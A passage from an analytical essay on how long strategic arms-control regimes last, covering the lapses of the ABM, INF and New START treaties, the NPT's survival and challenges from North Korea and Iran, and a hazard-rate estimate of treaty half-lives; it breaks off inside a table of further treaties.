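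The American build-up was modest. The United States installed its first interceptor in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. That is less than half the number Clinton had asked Russia to accept in Alaska, and fewer than the 68 that Russia keeps around Moscow. But any nationwide defence would have broken the treaty, as would the interceptor that an American warship used to shoot down a mock long-range missile in 2020. The United States is now planning Golden Dome, a shield with layers in space. The Federation of American Scientists considers it incompatible with the idea that each side accepts being vulnerable to the other. Russian officials had warned in 2000 that a small system could grow, and about 25 years later an American president proposed something on the scale they feared.

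In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal and the defences that followed. Their progress since then has been uneven, by Kristensen and colleagues' account:

- **Avangard** is a glider that separates from its missile and manoeuvres towards the target, which makes it hard to intercept. The first regiment was fully equipped in December 2021.
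- **Sarmat** is a heavy missile that Russia had meant to introduce in 2018. A failed test in September 2024 badly damaged its silo. A test in May 2026 succeeded, the first known success in four years, but in March there were still no Sarmats on duty.
- **Burevestnik** is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with nearly a dozen failed tests. An attempt to recover one from the sea killed seven people.

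It is hard to say how much of this the lapse caused. Sarmat replaces a missile that Russia first deployed in 1988, so Russia would have needed something like it anyway. Avangard and Burevestnik are easier to explain as responses to missile defence, since Russia already had plenty of ordinary warheads. It has about 1,600 on its missiles today, far too many for 44 interceptors to stop. The lapse therefore seems to have cost both countries a lot of money without undermining Russia's ability to retaliate.

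### After the INF Treaty

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended. The test used a Mk-41 launcher, which made Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania look more reasonable than it had in January.

The US took longer to field a weapon. In April 2024 the Army brought a launcher called Typhon, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. The location fits the American complaint that the treaty had limited what the US could deploy against China.

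Russia had a head start with the 9M729. Kristensen and colleagues assume it has four battalions of the missile, with a total of 16 launchers. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August, and debris found in early 2026 confirmed its use. Russia also has a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry at least six warheads. Russia first used the Oreshnik against Ukraine in November 2024 and appears to have deployed it in Belarus by the end of 2025.

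Between these events there was an informal limit. In 2019 Putin promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. If the United States was right about the 9M729, Russia was already breaking the promise when he made it. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry dropped the moratorium, citing American deployments in Asia and Europe. By then Russia had been using the Oreshnik for nine months, so the ministry was mostly acknowledging what had already happened. The promise had not restrained Russia much. It came with no inspections, and the two countries disagreed about whether Russia had already deployed such missiles when it was made.

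### Ten months without New START

The six-month arrangement that diplomats discussed in Abu Dhabi in February 2026 has never become an agreement. According to Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026), Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner negotiated it on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine. The State Department's arms control officials took no active part. An American official said the arrangement would have to be "a handshake".

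The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that there was an "understanding". The White House press secretary said she was not aware of any deal. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, was asked whether the two countries were quietly keeping to the limits. "I know of no such agreement," he replied, according to RFE/RL's *New START*, and added that the limits no longer bound the United States. Most likely, the envoys reached an understanding and Trump never adopted it.

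That leaves a conditional Russian pledge. According to Liang, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the central limits only as long as the United States did. The United States has made no matching promise. Putin's original offer covered one year, so Russia will have to decide early in 2027 whether to continue.

Neither country seems to have exceeded the old limits yet. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, wrote at the end of September that there had been no sign of extra warheads or launchers on either side. But small changes would be difficult to see. Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia appears to remain below the limits, yet their own estimates of warheads on Russian missiles add up to 1,596, slightly more than the 1,550 that New START allowed. The discrepancy is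 probably estimation error, but it shows how little outsiders can now say about compliance. Treaty declarations used to supply official figures, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, now has to rely on estimates. For the United States, *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts the number of warheads on ballistic missiles at about 1,370, which leaves more room under the limit.

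Both countries could deploy many more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800 and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, loading submarines many months, and changing the land-based missiles several years.

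The United States has begun to prepare some of these options. A law passed in July 2025 provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had converted to comply with New START, and allowed the work to start in March 2026. The Air Force is ready to put several warheads on its current land-based missiles and restore nuclear weapons to all its B-52 bombers if the president orders it, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Air Force has also left open how many warheads its next land-based missile, Sentinel, will carry.

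#### Talks about talks

Diplomacy has produced little. The United States sent Russia and China detailed proposals for first steps early in the year, and Trump talked about "denuclearization" around his visit to Beijing in May. He rejected a reporter's suggestion that he meant a version of New START with China added, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had no dialogue on the subject. Peskov said on 28 September that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical. Three weeks later, Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming them, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026).

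Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump said they were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Xi called for every effort to prevent nuclear war and for adherence to the NPT. He also said nuclear weapons should eventually be eliminated. A Reuters report in The Queenslander, *Nuclear arms control dominates superpower three-way* (2026), notes that he had said this before while China was expanding its arsenal. Putin's reported remarks were about Ukraine and the three powers' joint responsibility for peace.

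The official text of their joint declaration, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), deals with nuclear weapons in two sentences. The first repeats the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The second commits the three countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation. China's signature is some progress, because in February it had refused to join disarmament negotiations. But the declaration sets no limits, date or agenda. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, with the United States alone or with China as well, although he thought meetings of the three leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)).

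### Were there really fifty years of limits?

Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* calls it historically inaccurate to describe the expiry of New START as the end of half a century of restraint, and the dates support that objection. Many people described it this way, including the Federation of American Scientists, which wrote that there was no treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons "for the first time since 1972".

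| Period | Limits on long-range offensive weapons | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 1972 to October 1977 | SALT I Interim Agreement, the five-year freeze on missile launchers | In force |
| October 1977 to June 1979 | SALT I limits | Expired, but both governments said they would keep to them |
| June 1979 to November 1986 | SALT II | Signed, never ratified, largely observed |
| November 1986 to December 1994 | None in effect; START I signed in July 1991 | **No ratified treaty in force** |
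| December 1994 to December 2009 | START I, joined in June 2003 by the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | In force |
| December 2009 to February 2011 | SORT alone | In force, but without verification, and its limit applied only from the end of 2012 |
| February 2011 to February 2026 | New START | In force, suspended by Russia from February 2023 |
| Since February 2026 | None | Russia says it will keep to New START's limits while the United States does |

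For just over 17 years, from October 1977 to December 1994, no ratified treaty limited long-range offensive weapons. Even if SALT I counts as a ratified treaty (Congress approved it by an ordinary vote), binding limits covered only about 36 of the 53 years before New START expired. Including the years of informal observance raises the total to about 45.

The popular claim is correct in one narrower sense, because at least one treaty always limited strategic arms of some kind from 1972 to 2026. The ABM Treaty was in force throughout the gap, and START I took effect before that treaty ended. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) makes the safer claim that New START was the eighth formal agreement on strategic forces since 1972 and the last still in force.

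#### How SALT II worked without ratification

SALT II capped each side at 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, with lower limits on those carrying several warheads or cruise missiles. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the Senate never held one.

Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but as president he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He kept that promise in 1985 by ordering the Navy to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit. In May 1986, citing Soviet violations, he announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions. That November the Air Force equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed.

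The informal arrangement lasted more than seven years, longer than the treaty would have, because the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985. It helped that the ceilings were close to what both countries already planned to have, and that satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers. New START's most important limit is on warheads, which satellites cannot easily count. An informal New START would therefore be harder to keep up than the informal SALT II was, even if Russia and the United States both wanted to.

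### Survivable, or not yet paid for?

One reading of this history is that lapses are survivable. Each country can still destroy the other with or without a treaty, and neither gains much from a few hundred more warheads. Governments kept to SALT II without being legally bound, and they seem to be keeping to New START now. The end of the ABM Treaty did not stop reductions, because Bush and Putin had signed SORT three weeks earlier.

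However, most of these lapses happened while other limits were in place. START I and its inspections continued for seven years after the ABM Treaty ended, and New START was in force when the INF Treaty ended. The closest precedent for today is the period from 1986 to 1994, when no limits on long-range offensive weapons were in effect. It passed safely, but the Cold War was ending, and Reagan and then Bush negotiated START I with Gorbachev for much of that time. Relations are now much worse, and China is building up its arsenal as well.

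The present restraint also has a less reassuring explanation. In *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, says the Pentagon does not want extra warheads to compete with the replacement of its ageing missiles, submarines and bombers. Most of those programmes are late and over budget. If that competition is the main reason, American restraint could end once the money and factories are available.

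The other reading is that the harm takes time to appear. Elliott expects intelligence estimates to become less precise without inspections. Military commanders would then plan for a wider range of possible threats and ask for more weapons. He also worries that expertise will be lost, because experienced inspectors are no longer training their successors. The lapse also ended New START's promise not to interfere with the satellites used to check compliance. If one of them stopped working today, analysts might suspect that an attack had begun.

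The timing of past responses supports this second reading. Putin presented his new weapons almost 16 years after the ABM Treaty ended, and the United States stationed a launcher in Asia nearly five years after the INF Treaty ended. Ten quiet months are therefore very weak evidence about the eventual harm from losing New START.

Still, the longer after a lapse a build-up comes, the easier it is to blame the lapse for weapons that a government would have built anyway. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council that he favours a modest increase in deployed American warheads because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. That reason would exist even if Russia were still allowing inspections, though New START would have been an obstacle to the increase. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, thinks Russia and China would probably respond to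 such an increase. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) describes a build-up as possible but "by no means inevitable".

The view that the harm from lapsed limits comes late seems closer to the truth, although the harm so far has been bearable. Russia's decision on its one-year pledge and the Navy's decision on its submarine tubes will be early tests of this view. The lapses have been bearable partly because nuclear forces change slowly, which gives a rival months or years to notice and respond. Rivals may not get that much warning if limits on software lapse.

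## Why has the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived?

The NPT has about 190 members, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. The treaty has lasted mainly because most members never wanted nuclear weapons, so they give up little by keeping their promise. Inspections alone rarely stopped the few that did want them. Alliances, sanctions and sometimes air strikes played a large part in stopping those countries.

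### The bargain and its safeguards

Five countries met the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons in exchange for two promises. Under Article IV, members that can help others develop civilian nuclear energy must do so. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to disarm.

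The non-nuclear states took on firmer duties than the five recognised nuclear states. Inspectors check the non-nuclear states, but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and nobody inspects the nuclear states for progress towards it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the non-nuclear states through safeguards, which work much like a financial audit. A government declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors then measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the accounts. They aim to detect quickly the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the IAEA takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

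This system has two weaknesses. An audit of declared material may miss a plant that a government never declared. A member can also legally build an enrichment plant under inspection, learn how to run it, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

Amending the treaty to fix such problems is almost impossible. Under Article VIII in the UNODA text, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. Members have never amended the NPT and have adapted it through new IAEA rules and conference decisions instead.

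### How a 25-year treaty became permanent

From the start, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT to be permanent. Some American allies, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever. The compromise in Article X was a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Ending the treaty was not an option. The majority's choice would bind all parties without new ratification.

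That conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, and 175 of the 178 parties attended, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995). Canada proposed an indefinite extension and found 110 co-sponsors, as the United Nations (1995) record of the debate shows. A majority required only 90 states. Indonesia and 13 others proposed rolling 25-year periods instead.

Canada's side could therefore have won a vote, but many governments wanted to avoid one. A large minority that lost a vote on a permanent duty might have felt less bound by it. Many developing countries feared that an indefinite extension would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons forever. According to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020), Indonesia and South Africa offered a compromise that tied permanence to a set of disarmament goals and stronger reviews. The final decision,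 in the text published by FAS (1996), extended the treaty "as a majority exists" for doing so, which meant that opponents did not have to vote on it.

The members made several promises in return for the indefinite extension, and most of them remain unfulfilled:

- **A ban on nuclear tests by 1996.** Governments finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.
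- **A ban on producing material for bombs.** Governments have never negotiated a text.
- **"Systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals.** The United States and Russia made large cuts, but no treaty now limits their forces, and China is expanding its own.
- **A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.** This promise came in a separate resolution. Egypt and other Arab states had refused to agree to the extension without progress on Israel's nuclear programme, according to the Acronym Institute. UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution Middle East* reports that Arab states still regard the resolution as their reason for agreeing. No such zone exists.
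- **Stronger reviews.** The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Decisions and resolution adopted by the Conference* (1995) provided for a conference every five years, with a preparatory meeting in each of the three years before it. Members have held these meetings, apart from a delay during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A Canadian diplomat described the goal as "permanence with accountability", but the non-nuclear states got much less accountability than permanence. They gave up their best means of pressure, the threat to refuse a long extension, in return for promises that carried no penalty for breaking them.

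The indefinite extension probably did help the treaty last. Under Indonesia's plan, the NPT would have come up for renewal in 2020. By then the United States had left the INF Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran, and members would have had 25 years of broken promises to complain about.

### Outsiders, cheats and a disputed exit

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Israel probably had its first weapon by about 1967 and has never acknowledged having one. India tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. None of the three can join as a nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty limits that status to countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

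India's 1974 test led the main exporters of nuclear technology to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules. In 1995 NPT members agreed that a country should accept safeguards on all its nuclear material before receiving new supplies. In 2005 the United States began to open nuclear trade with India anyway, and many suppliers followed, as Kimball and Rydell note. India got much of the civilian help the treaty offers without giving up its weapons. This undercut the bargain for states that had given up theirs, but none of them left the treaty over it.

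#### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969 and accepted regular inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had secretly tried several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre that IAEA inspectors already visited. Those inspectors had found the declared material in order but had no routine access to the other buildings.

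The IAEA responded by extending its inspections beyond declared material. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which a government also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that may reveal secret enrichment.

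More than 140 countries have brought the Additional Protocol into force. But it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it. Iran signed it but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

#### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. Once inspections began, samples soon showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

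North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. The treaty has no provision for pausing a notice, and many governments held that North Korea had to start again. Even if they were right, a new notice period would have ended that April.

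Members have avoided ruling on North Korea's status since it announced its withdrawal. Accepting the withdrawal might seem to reward North Korea for leaving, but if it is still a member, then a member has tested nuclear weapons six times. The 2011 fact sheet *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* lists 188 parties and states that the number excludes North Korea.

The duty to explain a withdrawal to the Security Council did little good when North Korea left the treaty. The Council did not punish the withdrawal, and imposed sanctions only in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. But other states did not follow North Korea out. Even South Korea and Japan, the two neighbours with the most reason to respond, stayed in the treaty.

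#### Iran

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970, but inspectors can no longer account for its most dangerous nuclear material. Its troubles with the IAEA began in 2002, when an exile group revealed an undeclared enrichment site at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council later imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the sanctions returned in 2025.

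On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and it has not said what happened to that uranium.

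A wider war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, but they did not reach a final agreement within the 60 days allowed, which ended in August, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

Meanwhile, in June, the IAEA's board demanded access to Iran's sites and an account of the uranium, but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, as Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3 for a referral. Russia and China, which had both supported the 2006 referral, voted against. Since both can veto any action by the Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls such action unlikely.

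At the IAEA board's November meeting, the director general reported that inspectors had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented visits to the bombed sites. Iran replied that the United States, as a board member, would learn what inspectors found and could use it to plan new attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

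This argument describes a real problem, even though it is convenient for a government that may be hiding uranium. Safeguards require a country to disclose where its nuclear material is, and here one of the governments receiving that information is at war with the country.

Iranian politicians have openly debated leaving the NPT since the summer. In September a member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, while the secretary of Iran's top security council said the decision would depend on American behaviour. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that neither Russia nor China supported an exit. In November calls to reconsider membership spread to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, according to Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026). On 23 November the head of a parliamentary committee said several withdrawal bills were ready and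 awaiting the leadership's decision, RIA Novosti reported.

Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that orders from above were not to withdraw from the treaty, and that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. Until then, even discussing withdrawal in parliament could be damaging, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate. He was speaking for himself, but his reasoning is sound, because giving notice of withdrawal would warn Iran's enemies before Iran had anything to deter them with. If Iran's leaders think the same way, they are staying because leaving is dangerous, and their membership is weak evidence of whether they want a bomb.

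### Three failed conferences

NPT members have now failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row. Because these conferences work by consensus, a single government can block the result. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives the main obstacle each time:

| Conference | What blocked agreement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States rejected a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
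| 2022 | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it |

In 2026 Iran also objected because the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up without putting the text to the members. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

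*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that future ones should not focus on such issues. But Viet said that members had also disagreed about other parts of the text. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Regional issues are also hard to set aside because one of them, the Middle East, was part of the deal that secured the 1995 extension.

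The treaty's legal force does not depend on a final document, so the failures do not threaten it. Members also failed to agree on one in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and in 1995 they made the treaty permanent but could not agree on a final declaration. Viet's word "disastrous" is therefore too strong if it means the NPT is about to collapse. The failures matter because the reviews were supposed to hold the nuclear-weapon states to their promises. The Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) describes the review process as "becoming irrelevant".

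### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time. Counting Israel, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, and there are nine today.

| Countries | Weapons | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | First tests between 1945 and 1964 | Nuclear-weapon states; France and China joined only in 1992 |
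| Israel | Probably since about 1967 | Never joined |
| India | First test in 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | First tests in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its exit in 2003 |
| South Africa | Built six, then dismantled them | Joined in 1991, after dismantling them |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up by 1996 | Joined in 1993 and 1994 as non-nuclear states |

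The dates do not support giving the NPT all the credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers below what Kennedy feared, though people often credit it. When the treaty entered into force in March 1970, there were already four fewer nuclear powers than he had feared for that year. Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he described what might happen "unless we are successful". His numbers were a warning, and they probably reflected how many countries could build a bomb more than how many would choose to.

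The table contains better evidence for the treaty. No country has tested a nuclear weapon while it was undisputedly a non-nuclear member. Of the four countries that built their first nuclear weapon after 1970, India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the treaty at the time, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test.

### What kept members in, and kept most of them from the bomb?

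The simplest explanation is that most members never wanted nuclear weapons. By the usual counts, only about 30 countries have ever seriously considered building them, fewer than 20 tried, and ten succeeded. Well over a hundred members have therefore complied with the treaty and had no wish to break it, which explains why so few have left. Their compliance also makes the NPT look more effective than it is, because most of them would have done the same without it.

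American protection, and the threat of losing it, helped persuade some countries that were interested in nuclear weapons to stop pursuing them. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s and dropped it when the United States threatened the alliance that protected it from the North. It ratified the NPT in 1975. Taiwan also stopped under American pressure. A little over thirty non-nuclear states now rely on American nuclear protection, including Germany and Japan, which could both build a bomb. Most South Koreans tell pollsters that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, so South Korea's adherence to the treaty still depends heavily on the alliance.

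The cost of building a bomb probably matters less. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium is difficult, and export controls make it slower and more expensive. But Pakistan and North Korea built bombs while poor. Japan is rich, owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium and has not built a bomb.

Military force has a mixed record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme, and an Israeli air strike in 2007 destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building. But after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger and better hidden programme. The 2025 strikes wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants but led Iran to shut inspectors out of the damaged sites. Attacks can therefore delay a bomb but also end the inspections that show how close a country is to having one.

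The treaty's own effect is hard to separate from these other factors. Comparing members with non-members is misleading, since countries that had already decided against the bomb were the most willing to join. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all changed course for domestic and regional reasons before they joined.

The treaty seems to have helped in more modest ways. It let those countries prove to their neighbours that they had stopped. Inspections also exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992, and the board's findings gave governments a legal basis for sanctions on Iran. Without the treaty, the United States would still have pressed its allies not to build a bomb, but would have found it harder to win support for pressure on its enemies. That support depends heavily on the great powers agreeing, as the referral in September shows.

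The NPT has lasted because it requires little of most members and because leaving attracts dangerous attention. Its large membership also helps, because one exit does not end the treaty. Alliances and pressure have done more than the treaty itself to keep the number of nuclear powers small, though the treaty made that pressure easier to apply.

### Three meanings of survival

A treaty's survival can mean that it is still in force, that its members comply with it, or that it achieves its aim. The NPT has clearly survived in the first sense, since it is legally permanent and has lost at most one member in 56 years.

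Compliance is good but incomplete. The IAEA's board has found six members in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is about 3 per cent of the membership, but a much larger share of the members that have ever tried to build a bomb. Nobody can now verify whether Iran is complying. The five nuclear-weapon states have no disarmament negotiations under way, more than half a century after they promised to pursue them "in good faith". The world does have over 80 per cent fewer warheads than at the peak in 1986, but most of those cuts came from the end of the Cold War and from deals between Washington and Moscow.

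The NPT has mostly achieved its aim of keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, but not its aim of disarmament. There are three more nuclear powers today than in 1970, and only one of the three was ever a member of the treaty.

A treaty can stay in force without achieving its aim, but managing a risk permanently requires achieving it. The NPT failed to stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons but was still useful, because other countries could deter one more small nuclear power. If a single violator could use a technology to cause a global catastrophe, the regime governing it would need a better record than the NPT's.

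## How long do limits on strategic technology last, in numbers?

Based on the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, New START and the NPT, the estimated half-life of limits on strategic technology is about 31 years, meaning that about half of a large group of such regimes would have ended by that age. Four treaties are too few to rule out a half-life of 10 years or of 150. Adding nine more treaties raises the estimate to 57 years, but counting only agreements between military rivals lowers it to about 16. For a new agreement between rivals, 15 to 35 years seems a reasonable guess. The hazard rates and half-lives below are original calculations from the treaties' dates, up to 5 December 2026, not published findings.

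### Three endings in 132.6 treaty-years

Averaging the lifespans of only the treaties that have ended nearly always gives too low a figure, because the treaties that last longest are the ones still running. The three that have ended lasted 29.7, 31.2 and 15.0 years, an average of about 25 years. This average leaves out the NPT, a censored case that has lasted 56.8 years so far and is still in force.

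A better method is to add up all the years in which a treaty could have ended, including the NPT's. The four treaties total 132.6 treaty-years before rounding, and three of them ended.

**Hazard rate** = endings ÷ treaty-years = 3 ÷ 132.6 = 0.0226, or about 2.3 per cent a year

This assumes that the hazard rate, *h*, is the same for every treaty and at every age. The chance that a treaty lasts at least *t* years is then e^(−*ht*). The likelihood of the whole record, with three endings and one survivor, is proportional to *h*³ × e^(−132.6*h*), which is highest when *h* is 3 ÷ 132.6. The half-life is the age at which e^(−*ht*) falls to one half.

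**Half-life** = ln 2 ÷ *h* = 0.693 ÷ 0.0226 = about 31 years

The average lifespan at the same hazard rate would be longer, about 44 years, because a few regimes would last a very long time.

With only three endings in 132.6 treaty-years, luck could easily have made the observed hazard rate too high or too low. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.47 to 6.6 per cent a year, which corresponds to half-lives of roughly 150 and 10 years. At 6.6 per cent, there would be almost nine endings on average, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only 2.5 per cent. At 0.47 per cent, the average would be 0.6, and three or more endings would also have a 2.5 per cent chance.

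The estimate also depends on what counts as an ending and which treaties belong in the set.

| Way of counting | Endings | Treaty-years | Hazard rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four treaties, by legal dates | 3 | 132.6 | 2.3% | 31 years |
| INF Treaty ends in December 2016 and New START in February 2023, when they arguably stopped working | 3 | 127.0 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| NPT left out | 3 | 75.9 | 4.0% | 17.5 years |
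| New START's scheduled expiry does not count as an ending | 2 | 132.6 | 1.5% | 46 years |

People dispute when the INF Treaty and New START stopped working, but the choice of dates changes the half-life by only two years. The other two choices have a much larger effect.

Leaving out the NPT would make treaties look short-lived, because it is the only one of the four still in force. The case for leaving it out is that most of its members never wanted the weapons they gave up, while the other three treaties limited weapons that both sides wanted.

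Permanent risk management depends on limits staying in force, so an estimate for that purpose should count New START's expiry as a failure, because its limits stopped being binding and nothing replaced them. This makes 31 years a better starting point than 46, the figure that leaves the expiry out. A study of whether states keep their word should exclude the expiry, since neither government broke a promise by letting a fifteen-year treaty end after fifteen years.

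### Nine more treaties

The oldest addition is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It set their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75 and limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. The treaty was to last at least until the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Many Japanese naval officers resented Japan's lower ratio. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date it allowed. By then the Japanese navy had begun planning the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the permitted size.

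The other eight date from after the Second World War.

| Treaty | What it limits | Entered into force | What has happened to it | Years counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers | 17 August 1923 | Ended 31 December 1936 | 13.4 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 23 June 1961 | In force | 65.5 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | 10 October 1963 | In force | 63.2 |
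| Outer Space Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | 10 October 1967 | In force | 59.2 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 26 March 1975 | In force | 51.7 |
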